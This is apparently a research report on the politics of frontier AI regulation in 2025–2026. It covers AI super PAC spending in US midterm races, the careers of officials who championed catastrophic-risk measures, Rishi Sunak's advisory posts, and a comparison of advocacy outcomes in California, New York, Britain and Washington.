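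The networks have announced much higher fundraising totals than they reported in their official filings. Leading the Future reported raising $50.1 million in 2025 but soon afterwards announced a total of more than $125 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The announced figure may include pledges and later donations. By July 2026, the two networks said they had raised a combined total of more than $200 million, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

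### The New York primary

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary on June 23, 2026, would in effect choose its next member of Congress.

Leading the Future made Bores its main target because he had written one of the first state AI safety laws, the kind of law the group's national framework would override. In his concession speech, Bores said that some of the most powerful people on the planet had "decided they wanted to make me an example".

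The network spent about $8.1 million against him. Figures for the spending on his side differ, mainly because they count different groups:

- **Public First alone** spent roughly $13 million, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks implies the same amount, while Sataua gives about $15 million.
- **All AI super PACs that favor safety rules** spent $19 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Adding the money against Bores gives the $27 million in the title.
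- **All outside groups**, including those with no interest in AI, spent more than $40 million. This includes $10 million from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, in support of another candidate, Micah Lasher.

Bores therefore had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him.

AI super PACs often leave AI out of their advertisements. The Texas Tribune (2026) described groups with generic names that supported at least seven congressional candidates in Texas and ran advertisements that did not mention AI. A group can punish a politician for an AI bill by attacking them on any subject that voters dislike more. In New York, however, AI was hard for voters to miss because Bores made regulating it a central part of his campaign.

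Lasher won with about 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third.

### Deterrence, backfire or an ordinary defeat

Adam Kovacevich runs Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed SB 53. He told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future's message was that anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target. Public First wanted to show that it would support such people, but Bores's defeat made that promise less convincing.

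The attacks on Bores could deter other legislators even if they did not decide the race, because those legislators may notice only that he sponsored a frontier AI law, faced $8 million in hostile spending and lost. There is little sign of this so far. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously a month before the primary, when Bores was already a well-known target. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticized AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate and won on the same day Bores lost, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. However, deterrence is hard to detect because a politician who decides not to write a bill leaves no record of that decision.

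Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigned for both of Wiener's bills, thinks Leading the Future's attack on Bores backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also noted that the network did not celebrate the result. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The attack probably brought him attention and donors. But candidates often rise in the polls as voters get to know them, and the $19 million spent supporting him could explain much of his rise.

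Factors that had little to do with AI could also explain the result. Lasher was the favorite, and he was endorsed by Governor Kathy Hochul, Bloomberg, and Nadler, for whom he had once worked. The gap was only four points, so the attacks, Bloomberg's $10 million, or Nadler's endorsement could each have decided the result.

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores, so Leading the Future did not get a congressman who opposes safety rules. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Advocates still lost a candidate who had carried the bill through the legislature and negotiated its text with the governor. Lasher had supported the bill but not led it, and he has no political debt to the safety groups.

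### Wiener's election in San Francisco

Wiener ran in California's 11th district for the seat that Nancy Pelosi will leave in January 2027. It was San Francisco's first open House seat in nearly four decades, according to KQED's *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). In November he faced Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi endorsed. Chan conceded the day after the election (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*).

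Public First Action put more than $3 million into supporting Wiener, and his opponents criticized the group's ties to Anthropic. Wiener answered that the group supported him because he had introduced and passed AI rules before any other American legislator, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), which summarizes an interview with MIT Technology Review. Voters have reason to ask whether he would support rules that Anthropic opposed, since the company supported SB 53 and would have to obey any federal law he wrote. His record is partly reassuring, because he kept a ban on releasing dangerous models in SB 1047 until the end, when Anthropic's support for the bill was still lukewarm.

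Wiener's victory shows that a legislator can write two prominent frontier AI bills, make enemies in the industry and still win higher office in the city where much of that industry is based. It can't be read as a vote for AI safety, because he had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for years and was known for work on other subjects, such as net neutrality.

In Congress, Wiener promises to go well beyond SB 53. Scott Wiener's campaign's *Scott Wiener’s Tech Platform* calls for:

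- a civilian federal regulator for AI safety and security
- published safety frameworks, incident reports and complete "model specs", documents that describe how a company wants its model to behave
- minimum safety standards, with independent checks and steep fines
- power for courts to stop a company's development work if it repeatedly and willfully breaks the standards
- federal protection for whistleblowers

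The minimum standards would restore part of what Wiener gave up after Newsom's veto. Since the election, he has also asked for a "kill switch" requirement and opposed broad preemption of state laws. He wants a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats create one.

Wiener will have limited power at first. He will be a freshman, although in the majority party (Pho 2026, *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*). New members rarely chair committees, so he will need senior colleagues to move his bills. He told MIT Technology Review that he was only "cautiously optimistic", partly because President Trump has called concern about catastrophic AI risk a "hoax".

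### What the AI groups spent in the midterms

Published totals for the whole election cycle vary even more than those for New York, because they use different cutoff dates and definitions of an AI group. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) uses figures from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. The tracker records AI and cryptocurrency spending separately, but some headlines combine them. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a combined figure, more than two-thirds of which was cryptocurrency money.

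| Amount spent | Groups and races | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, congressional primaries | Sledge |
| $55.5 million | AI super PACs, federal races up to mid-August | Jenkins |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats, whole cycle | Sataua |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, whole cycle | White |

In late June, Rogelberg cited a count by the news site Transformer that put spending by groups that favor safety rules at nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by their opponents. Most of the difference came from New York.

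Both networks spent much less after the primaries. Sledge reports that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's sources thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It finished with just over $20 million left, which it could spend against future candidates like Bores.

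In the largest AI-related spending effort in a competitive November race, Leading the Future's Republican arm and a super PAC that supports data centers spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

Public First's record was also mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost, and about $857,000 supporting Scott Singer, a Florida Republican who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. This probably had more to do with the national swing to the Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress, than with anyone's position on AI.

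### Why win rates do not measure influence

A super PAC can achieve a high win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake is the clearest example, although it focused on cryptocurrency rather than AI. It claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, grouped the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

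Early results for the AI groups also did not show that the candidates needed the money. In March, candidates backed by Leading the Future won all three of the Republican House primaries it had entered in Texas and North Carolina, where it spent at least $500,000 on each race (Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026)). Because the seats were safely Republican, these wins all but guaranteed the group three friendly members of Congress.

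Determining whether spending changed a result requires estimating what would have happened without it, which is very difficult for a single race. Even a perfect estimate would miss influence beyond that result. A donation to a safe incumbent may buy goodwill that later helps kill a bill in committee, and a losing campaign may still frighten other politicians. Better evidence would come from legislators' behavior, such as whether they stopped sponsoring frontier bills after June or weakened them after hearing from a donor.

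Leading the Future has also achieved little by that measure. Congress did not pass the national framework the network wanted, and Illinois enacted a stronger frontier law than California's during the campaign. In October even Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the network also benefits when Congress does nothing, as long as states do not pass their own AI laws.

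### Data centers and catastrophic risk

Much of the anger at the industry in 2026 was about data centers. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on November 3, according to Stan. They usually complain about electricity bills, water and land, which local councils and utility regulators can address without knowing anything about frontier models. A moratorium on construction might slow AI development by limiting computing power, but it would not require companies to test their models or report when one escapes.

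In a commentary for Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* coverage, the AI researcher David Krueger disagreed that the vote was about data centers and argued that voters want a pause on AI itself. Polls partly support him. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75 percent of respondents had fears or concerns about AI's growth. But such a question also captures worry about jobs, children and privacy, and people who fear AI do not necessarily vote on it. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

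Candidates who oppose data centers may therefore be less useful to safety advocates than they appear. Many new members of Congress can satisfy their voters by protecting them from higher electricity bills, and would risk little politically by ignoring frontier models. Advocates will still have to persuade them that catastrophic risk warrants legislation.

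## How many champions there are and how many remain in office

Sixteen officials in Britain, the EU and the United States launched, negotiated or wrote a measure on catastrophic AI risk before the end of 2024. By early December 2026, eight of them still held the office from which they had acted. That number will fall to seven in January 2027, when Scott Wiener moves from the California Senate to Congress. All five who held executive office have left it, while most of the legislators have stayed.

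### The first group

The count depends on who is included. The first group is elected officials and ministers who, by December 31, 2024, had launched a summit or institute, issued an order, led negotiations on a law, or put their names to a bill or a published plan for one. EU commissioners count as ministers because they run the EU's executive.

This rule leaves out some people who were close to the measures. Kamala Harris attended the Bletchley summit but did not launch it, and Bruce Reed, who led the work on Joe Biden's order, was an unelected aide. By the end of 2024, Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and appointed a group of experts, and Peter Kyle had promised a British bill but not introduced one. The rule includes Maggie Hassan, who sponsored a bill with four other senators that December.

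If a person was last on record in an office well before December 2026, the table gives that month in parentheses.

| Official and office | Position in December 2026 | What became of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak, prime minister | Another public office: lost the July 2024 election but stayed on as an MP (October 2025) | Summits continued with other themes; institute kept and renamed |
| Michelle Donelan, technology secretary | Out of government after the same election | Seoul commitments still voluntary; several companies have weakened their promises |
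| Brando Benifei, MEP and co-rapporteur | Same office | Systemic-risk rules in force |
| Dragoș Tudorache, MEP and co-rapporteur | Out of Parliament | Same rules, in force |
| Thierry Breton, EU commissioner | Out of the Commission: resigned in 2024 | Same rules, in force |
| Joe Biden, president | Out: term ended in January 2025 | Reporting order revoked |
| Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary | Out of the cabinet: left with Biden's administration | Institute kept, renamed and given a new mission |
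| Chuck Schumer, Senate majority leader | Lost that post when his party lost its majority | Roadmap led to no law on catastrophic risk |
| Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, senators | Same office (September 2026) | Licensing outline never became a full bill; a narrower bill is stuck in committee |
| Mitt Romney, senator | Out of the Senate: term ended in January 2025 | Bill lapsed |
| Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan, senators | Same office (June 2026) | Same bill, lapsed |
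| Scott Wiener, California state senator | Same office until he joins the US House in January 2027 | First bill vetoed; second in force |

### Who stayed and who left

Eight of the 16 champions (50 percent) remain in the same office: Benifei, Blumenthal, Hawley, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan and Wiener. AI policy does not appear to have caused any of the other eight to leave. Most left because their party lost an election.

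Several of the 16 are borderline. Donelan played a smaller part than Sunak, Breton was neither elected nor a national minister, and Schumer's roadmap left the main question about testing to committees. Blumenthal and Hawley had published only an outline by the end of 2024. The list could arguably also include Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who wrote the roadmap with Schumer.

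| Group counted | Still in the same office | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| Without Donelan, Breton and Schumer | 8 of 13 | 62% |
| Without Blumenthal and Hawley | 6 of 14 | 43% |
| Without any of those five | 6 of 11 | 55% |
| With Schumer's three partners, if all three are still in office | 11 of 19 | 58% |

A looser test would count anyone who still held any elected office. That would add Sunak, who was still in Parliament in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak joins Microsoft and Anthropic* (2025), and Schumer, who remained a senator after his party lost its majority. The share would then be 10 of 16, or 63 percent. The stricter test better measures what advocates lost, because an ordinary member of Parliament cannot call a summit and a minority leader cannot decide which bills reach the floor.

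The share of champions still in office depends more on the type of office than on whether any borderline name is counted. None of the five executives remains in post, compared with eight of the 11 legislators (73 percent). Ordinary politics would produce this gap, because a new governing party replaces nearly all ministers, whatever they worked on. Sunak, Donelan and Raimondo therefore did no worse than their colleagues.

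New York's Assembly offers a rough comparison for legislators. Of its 150 members, 26 gave up their seats in 2026, five lost primaries and at least six lost in November. That is at least 37 departures, or 25 percent, in one election. The first group lost three of its 11 legislators, or 27 percent, over a period with one change of Congress and one European election. The rates are close, but the first group should lose a smaller share at each election because it is mostly US senators, who face voters every six years, while Assembly members face them every two. However, one of the group's three losses was Schumer's leadership post, and without it the rate would be 18 percent.

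There is no clear sign that champions leave office unusually fast, but a group of 16 could hide a large difference. If the 16 careers were independent, a result of 50 percent would be compatible with a true rate of about 28 to 72 percent. The estimate is even less certain than that because some champions lost their posts in the same elections. The British election removed two, and the American elections of 2024 removed Biden, Raimondo and Schumer from their posts. A better result for the Democrats that year could have kept Schumer and perhaps Raimondo in place. If both had stayed, the share remaining would have been 63 percent.

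### What happened to the measures

Seven of the 16 champions had a measure in place by the end of 2024: Sunak, Donelan, Benifei, Tudorache, Breton, Biden and Raimondo. Only Benifei is still in the same office. The other nine had passed or launched nothing by then, and seven of them remain in office. Most of this pattern is due to executives, who can start a program quickly but leave when the government changes, whereas a senator can stay for decades without getting a bill out of committee.

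The record of these measures gives some support to the idea that statutes last longer than executive orders or summits. Two of the AI Act's three champions have left office, but the 2026 amendments left its systemic-risk rules intact. The reporting duty in Biden's executive order ended on his successor's first day. The summits continued after Sunak left office, but each host could change the subject, and companies could revise the promises they had made at Seoul.

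However, the AI Act is the only frontier statute so far to face its authors' departure, and it has survived for only about two years since. California's SB 53 will not do so until January. Statutes can also be weakened while their authors are still in office. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties while Benifei was in Parliament, and Governor Kathy Hochul replaced most of New York's RAISE Act while both of its sponsors were in the legislature.

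The British and American institutes also complicate the idea, because both survived a change of governing party without a statute behind them. Each gave the new government experts it could redirect to its own priorities, such as cyberattacks and foreign AI systems. Biden's reporting duty was much less useful to a president who wanted lighter regulation. A measure without a statute may therefore last if the next government finds it useful, but that government can also change its purpose.

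Parts of a failed or revoked measure can also reappear in other people's bills. SB 53 includes Biden's compute threshold, and S. 2938 includes the Romney group's idea of federal examination before release.

### Sunak's work for AI companies

Sunak is the clearest case of a champion who went on to work for the industry. In 2025 he became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic and then to Microsoft. He had already taken a similar post at Goldman Sachs that July, according to Storyboard18's *Rishi Sunak appointed as Senior Adviser to Microsoft, Anthropic*. He said he would give his pay from the two technology companies to the Richmond Project, a charity he founded with his wife to improve numeracy.

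Former British ministers had to ask the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) for advice before taking such jobs. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) contains its letter on the Anthropic post. Sunak described the role as akin to an internal think tank, in which he would advise senior managers on economic and geopolitical trends. The committee set these conditions:

- He must not use privileged information from his time in office. This condition has no end date.
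- For two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the government for Anthropic, use his government contacts to help it, or start any contact with officials on its behalf.
- For the same two years, he must not advise the company on bids or contracts with the British government.
- His advice in that period must stay within strategy, economics and geopolitics, and must not conflict with his work as prime minister.

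In an October 2025 letter, ACOBA placed similar restrictions on Sunak's role at Microsoft. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK ex-PM Sunak lands roles at Microsoft, Anthropic* reports that ACOBA advised him not to lobby the government for the company.

The committee did not think anyone could reasonably see the Anthropic job as a reward. Sunak had made no decision specific to the company and had met it only once, at a roundtable. But that roundtable was the May 2023 Downing Street meeting, which Sunak later described as the reason he called world leaders together. His decision not to regulate also helped every frontier developer, including Anthropic. The committee partly acknowledged this, writing that some of his policies could look beneficial to the company. Its test was better at identifying favors to one firm than policies that benefited the whole industry.

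ACOBA found no suggestion that Sunak acted in office with a job in mind, and he told the committee that Anthropic first approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition. Giving away the pay removes the most obvious personal gain, but he still gets the access and standing that such a post brings.

He left office in July 2024, so the two-year conditions expired in July 2026, shortly before British ministers came under pressure to replace voluntary testing with law. A separate parliamentary ban on paid lobbying applies to him while he is an MP. His support for submitting dangerous models to an independent body is still useful to advocates and may be more persuasive because he knows the companies, but listeners should also know that he works for two of them.

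Matt Clifford made the same move. He joined Anthropic in 2026 while he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, and resigned from the agency in September after Chi Onwurah raised questions about a conflict of interest. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Times Higher Education, 2026) calls him the architect of Britain's AI strategy. He never held elected office, so he does not count as a champion. But British AI policy has relied on a few people with technical contacts, and the companies want to hire the same people.

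### The newer group

The same rule gives 17 new champions for 2025 and 2026. Twelve are legislators:

- **State legislatures:** Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes in New York, and Mary Edly-Allen and Daniel Didech in Illinois.
- **US House:** Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan, Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, the original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act.
- **US Senate:** Maria Cantwell, who published a framework on catastrophic risks.
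- **House of Commons:** Alex Sobel.

The other five are executives: Newsom, Hochul, Andy Burnham, Donald Trump and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Trump qualifies even though he has called concern about catastrophic AI risk a hoax, and Hochul qualifies because she negotiated a law that she also weakened. The rule counts what officials did, which is easier to check than what they believe.

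Counting seven borderline people would bring the total to 24. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a draft Senate bill but never introduced it. Mark Warner wrote an AI safety bill, and Marsha Blackburn cosponsored one written by someone else. Liam Byrne's committee called for legislation, and Henna Virkkunen enforces rules that she did not write.

Newcomers therefore outnumber the eight who left. At most 25 people from the two groups were in the relevant office in early December, across two continents and several legislatures. The EU has only Benifei, unless Virkkunen counts, although an author matters less once a law is in force.

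The number of people attached to any one measure is usually very small:

| Measure or letter | Named sponsors or signatories | Share of the members who could have joined |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley's outline, 2023 | 2 senators | 2% |
| MEPs' open letter, April 2023 | 12 members | 1.7% |
| Romney group's bill, December 2024 | 5 senators | 5% |
| California's SB 53 | 2 legislators | 1.7% of both chambers |
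| S. 2938, by June 2026 | 3 senators | 3% |
| FRONTIER Act, at introduction | 6 representatives | 1.4% |
| Letter supporting Sobel's bill | More than 70 MPs and peers | About 5% of both houses |

These shares understate how many people would vote for a measure. SB 53 had two listed sponsors but won 29 of 40 votes in the California Senate, and the European Parliament approved the AI Act by more than ten to one. The shares measure how many people are committed enough to keep a measure alive between votes. By that standard, the best-supported bill was probably Illinois's SB 315, whose sponsors included the House speaker and the Republican leaders of both chambers.

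Sobel's bill is the most fragile. He alone is in charge of it, the government opposes it, and the signatories of the supporting letter don't have to do anything more. Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" also depends on one prime minister staying in office until the negotiations finish. Wiener was the main author of both California bills, so his departure will show whether a state can keep strengthening a frontier AI law without the person who began it.

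### Successors in Sacramento and Albany

Torrez and Seldon report that Wiener will leave the California Senate when Nancy Pelosi gives up her House seat in January. He has no successor yet, but Matt Haney, who represents the eastern half of San Francisco in the state Assembly, is running for his Senate seat. Zhou (2026), in *Election Extra! Matt Haney gets started early for state senate bid*, reported in October that 52 of Haney's Assembly colleagues, about two-thirds of the chamber, had endorsed him.

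The timetable is also uncertain. Stephen Torres, a local Democratic club president, is already campaigning for Haney's Assembly seat, but the race could come in 2027 or not until 2028, according to Smith (2026) in *Stephen Torres is running for California Assembly*. Haney's endorsements make him a strong candidate and suggest that he could find votes for a bill, but they do not show that he would choose to legislate on AI safety.

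In California, most of what Newsom's agencies recommended in November needs a new law, but Wiener and Newsom both leave in January. Another legislator will have to write the bill under a new governor. That legislator would lack Wiener's two years of experience bargaining with the companies and the governor's office.

Bores gave up his New York Assembly seat to run for Congress and will be out of office at the end of the year. Vanessa Tantillo Aronson, also a Democrat, won his district in November. Micah Lasher, a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, is also leaving the Assembly, and Eli Northrup will take his seat.

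These losses should matter less in New York than in California. New York's law takes effect on January 1 whether or not Bores is in the Assembly, and the state's new AI office can add to it by regulation. Hochul, who negotiated the final text, won re-election, according to The Riverdale Press' *General Election results* (2026). In September, Gounardes, the act's Senate sponsor, was still pressing companies for stronger commitments. But if the legislature wants to restore the audits or the ban on releasing dangerous models, someone in the Assembly will have to take over Bores's work.

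## What the mediation model predicts for advocates

Champions alone cannot pass a law, so advocates also need help from governors, committee chairs and ministers who have never led on AI risk. The political mediation model predicts that letters and briefings will be enough where these officials are already sympathetic. Where they are not, it predicts that advocates will have to threaten something the officials value, usually their seats.

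### Nine cases compared

The table applies the model to nine measures. The decisive officials are those who controlled the next veto point, and they count as sympathetic only if evidence from before the decision shows it. All nine cases took place in open political systems. A question mark means others could reasonably classify the entry differently.

| Case | Decisive officials beforehand | Capable agency in support | Advocates' action | Gain | Does it fit the model? |
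|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British summit and institute, 2023 | Sympathetic: Sunak already had a taskforce | Partly: the taskforce was new (?) | Limited | Testing program, no law | Yes |
| EU systemic-risk rules, 2023 | Divided: Parliament for, three large governments against | Yes: the Commission | Limited | Binding law | Versions differ |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Newsom had voiced doubts (?) | No | Limited | Place on the agenda, then a veto | If Newsom was unsympathetic |
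| California SB 53, 2025 | Newsom had asked for proposals (?) | No | Limited | Weaker law | If Newsom was sympathetic |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Hochul had no clear record (?) | No | Limited | Law, after a rewrite | Unclear |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Sympathetic: leaders of both parties sponsored it (?) | No | Limited (?) | Law with audits | Yes |
| Labour's promised bill, 2024–2026 | Sympathetic: manifesto pledge (?) | Partly: expert institute without legal powers | Limited | Place on the agenda, no law | No |
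| S. 2938 in the US Senate, 2025–2026 | Unsympathetic: Cruz had blocked an earlier bill | Unclear (?) | Mostly limited | No law | Yes |
| White House measures, 2026 | Unsympathetic: Trump had revoked Biden's order | Weak (?) | Limited | Voluntary testing, one brief restriction | No |

Three cases fit the model and two do not. Whether the EU case fits depends on which version of the model one uses, and whether the other three fit depends on how one interprets a governor's actions.

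The stricter version of the model, in which limited action works only with both a sympathetic government and a capable agency, fits the evidence poorly. California, New York and Illinois all passed laws, although none of them seems to have had an agency with experience of frontier models.

The cases are a poor test of the model's most distinctive claim, that assertive action can make up for a lack of allies. Advocates hardly tried assertive action until the 2026 elections, after California and New York had already acted.

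### Why Newsom signed the second bill

Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, the California legislature passed both by comfortable majorities, and Gavin Newsom decided on both. Two of SB 1047's three sponsoring organizations also sponsored SB 53. A champion's presence therefore cannot explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

Pressure from supporters probably does not explain it either, because SB 1047 had plenty by the standards of this field. In September 2024, more than 4,000 people called Newsom's office to support the bill, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024). Over 7,000 people signed a petition, and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and 180 artists backed the bill. But these were all limited tactics. The callers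 were about one in 10,000 Californians, and Newsom could not run for governor again because of term limits.

Newsom's general position changed little between the two bills. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that shortly before the veto he told a technology conference he wanted regulation that "supports risk-taking, but not recklessness". In his veto message (California Governor's Office, 2024), he noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but also accepted that safety rules were necessary. In 2025 Wiener thanked him for helping to refine SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. A second veto would have meant rejecting a bill based on advice Newsom had asked for.

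The text changed much more. SB 53 was far weaker than SB 1047, and Wiener cut it back again in early September 2025. Three days later, Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill. A year earlier, the company had declined to explicitly support or oppose SB 1047 (Fortune, 2024). In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic praised the bill for using disclosure instead of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates".

Newsom had the clear support of one leading developer in 2025, but much of the industry still objected. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed five business groups against SB 53 and four more that opposed it unless amended, compared with more than 50 supporters.

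The federal context had changed too. In his veto message, Newsom cited guidance the US AI Safety Institute was developing. By September 2025, Trump had revoked Biden's reporting order, and the Senate had voted to let states keep their AI laws. These changes strengthened the case for a state law, but a federal one had been just as unlikely to pass in 2024.

Newsom probably signed SB 53 mainly because its text was weaker. One reason to think so is that the weaker text also explains Anthropic's endorsement. Another is that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act only after it was similarly weakened. But several things changed between the two California bills, and two bills are too few to separate the effects of those changes completely.

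Advocates seem to have won Newsom's signature mostly by asking for less, which fits the mediation model's claim that modest gains need fewer favorable conditions than far-reaching ones.

### Briefing British parliamentarians

ControlAI, which published the September 2026 letter in support of Alex Sobel's bill, relies mainly on private meetings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, described briefing more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. By May 5, 2026, the group had held over 160 meetings, and 125 parliamentarians had signed a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster and the others in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament.

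About three staff members did this work, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Nearly half of the politicians who had not supported the cause before a meeting later signed. The post compares the campaign with eight others and concludes that it is among the fastest and cheapest in recent British politics. Both writers acknowledge that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

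The briefings led to parliamentary action as well as signatures. Peers debated superintelligence twice, and on March 18, 2026, Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. According to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, the group also had lawyers prepare a complete AI bill, which it presented to the prime minister's office. By July the campaign had a prominent advocate in the House of Lords, the former Labour MP Luciana Berger (Ahmed 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

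Amenta and colleagues set a demanding standard for claims of influence. Researchers must show that a movement changed leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes that decided it, or how officials carried it out. The evidence that ControlAI influenced the content of Sobel's amendment meets this standard, but there is no comparable evidence that ControlAI changed ministers' plans for legislation.

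According to the post, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other pro-AI groups between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers and peers. But ministers control the time a bill needs in the Commons, so the campaign was strongest among people who could not give a bill that time.

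Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, which began in 2005, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. A supporting motion gained 412 MPs' signatures, and the government announced a bill within 18 months. Climate change was already a familiar issue, so the letters may not have been decisive. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, but according to the post, these produced only five to ten signatures. Briefings are clearly better for collecting signatures, but letters from constituents may matter more to a government that worries about re-election.

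Labour's failure to introduce its promised bill counts against the model. The party had a large majority and a manifesto pledge, so limited action by advocates should have produced a law. It would be circular to conclude that Labour was never truly sympathetic if the only evidence were the missing bill. A better explanation is that ministers wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration. The model focuses mainly on officials' domestic supporters and opponents, and makes no clear prediction about pressure from a foreign government.

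### The Senate and the White House

The model's prediction was correct in the US Senate. The sponsors of S. 2938 needed help from Ted Cruz and John Thune, who controlled the agenda, and did not get it. ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices by May 2026. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies warned Senate leaders that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The same day, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that there was essentially no chance of action before the midterms.

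Other Republican leaders were no more helpful. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, did not expect a vote, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves. Roll Call reported that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week. More cosponsors for S. 2938 would not have changed who set the agenda.

The White House is harder to explain. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes how Trump's administration spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety measures. An advocate using the model in March 2026 would have expected almost no action on AI safety from the administration, but that year it set up early testing and forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

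Anthropic's Mythos model changed what some officials thought they had to lose. In April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives about the model, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then argued for giving the government a voluntary first look at new models (TechCentral.ie).

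Opponents of regulation still shaped the result. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the canceled signing in May to industry pressure, even though many of Trump's supporters favored regulation. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, helped cut the review period to 30 days and kept the process voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

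As the model describes, officials acted because they saw a benefit or a threat to their own work. But that reason came from a new product, and there is no clear sign that it came from a movement. The case does not refute a theory about movements, but it shows that policy can change without the conditions the theory lists, and that the people already involved in policymaking then decide how far the change goes.

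### Incidents, public opinion and industry consent

Alarming events explain the timing of many decisions better than the model does. LaCasse writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the Senate talks between Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar owed much to an Anthropic researcher's resignation. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The talks stalled before the end of the month.

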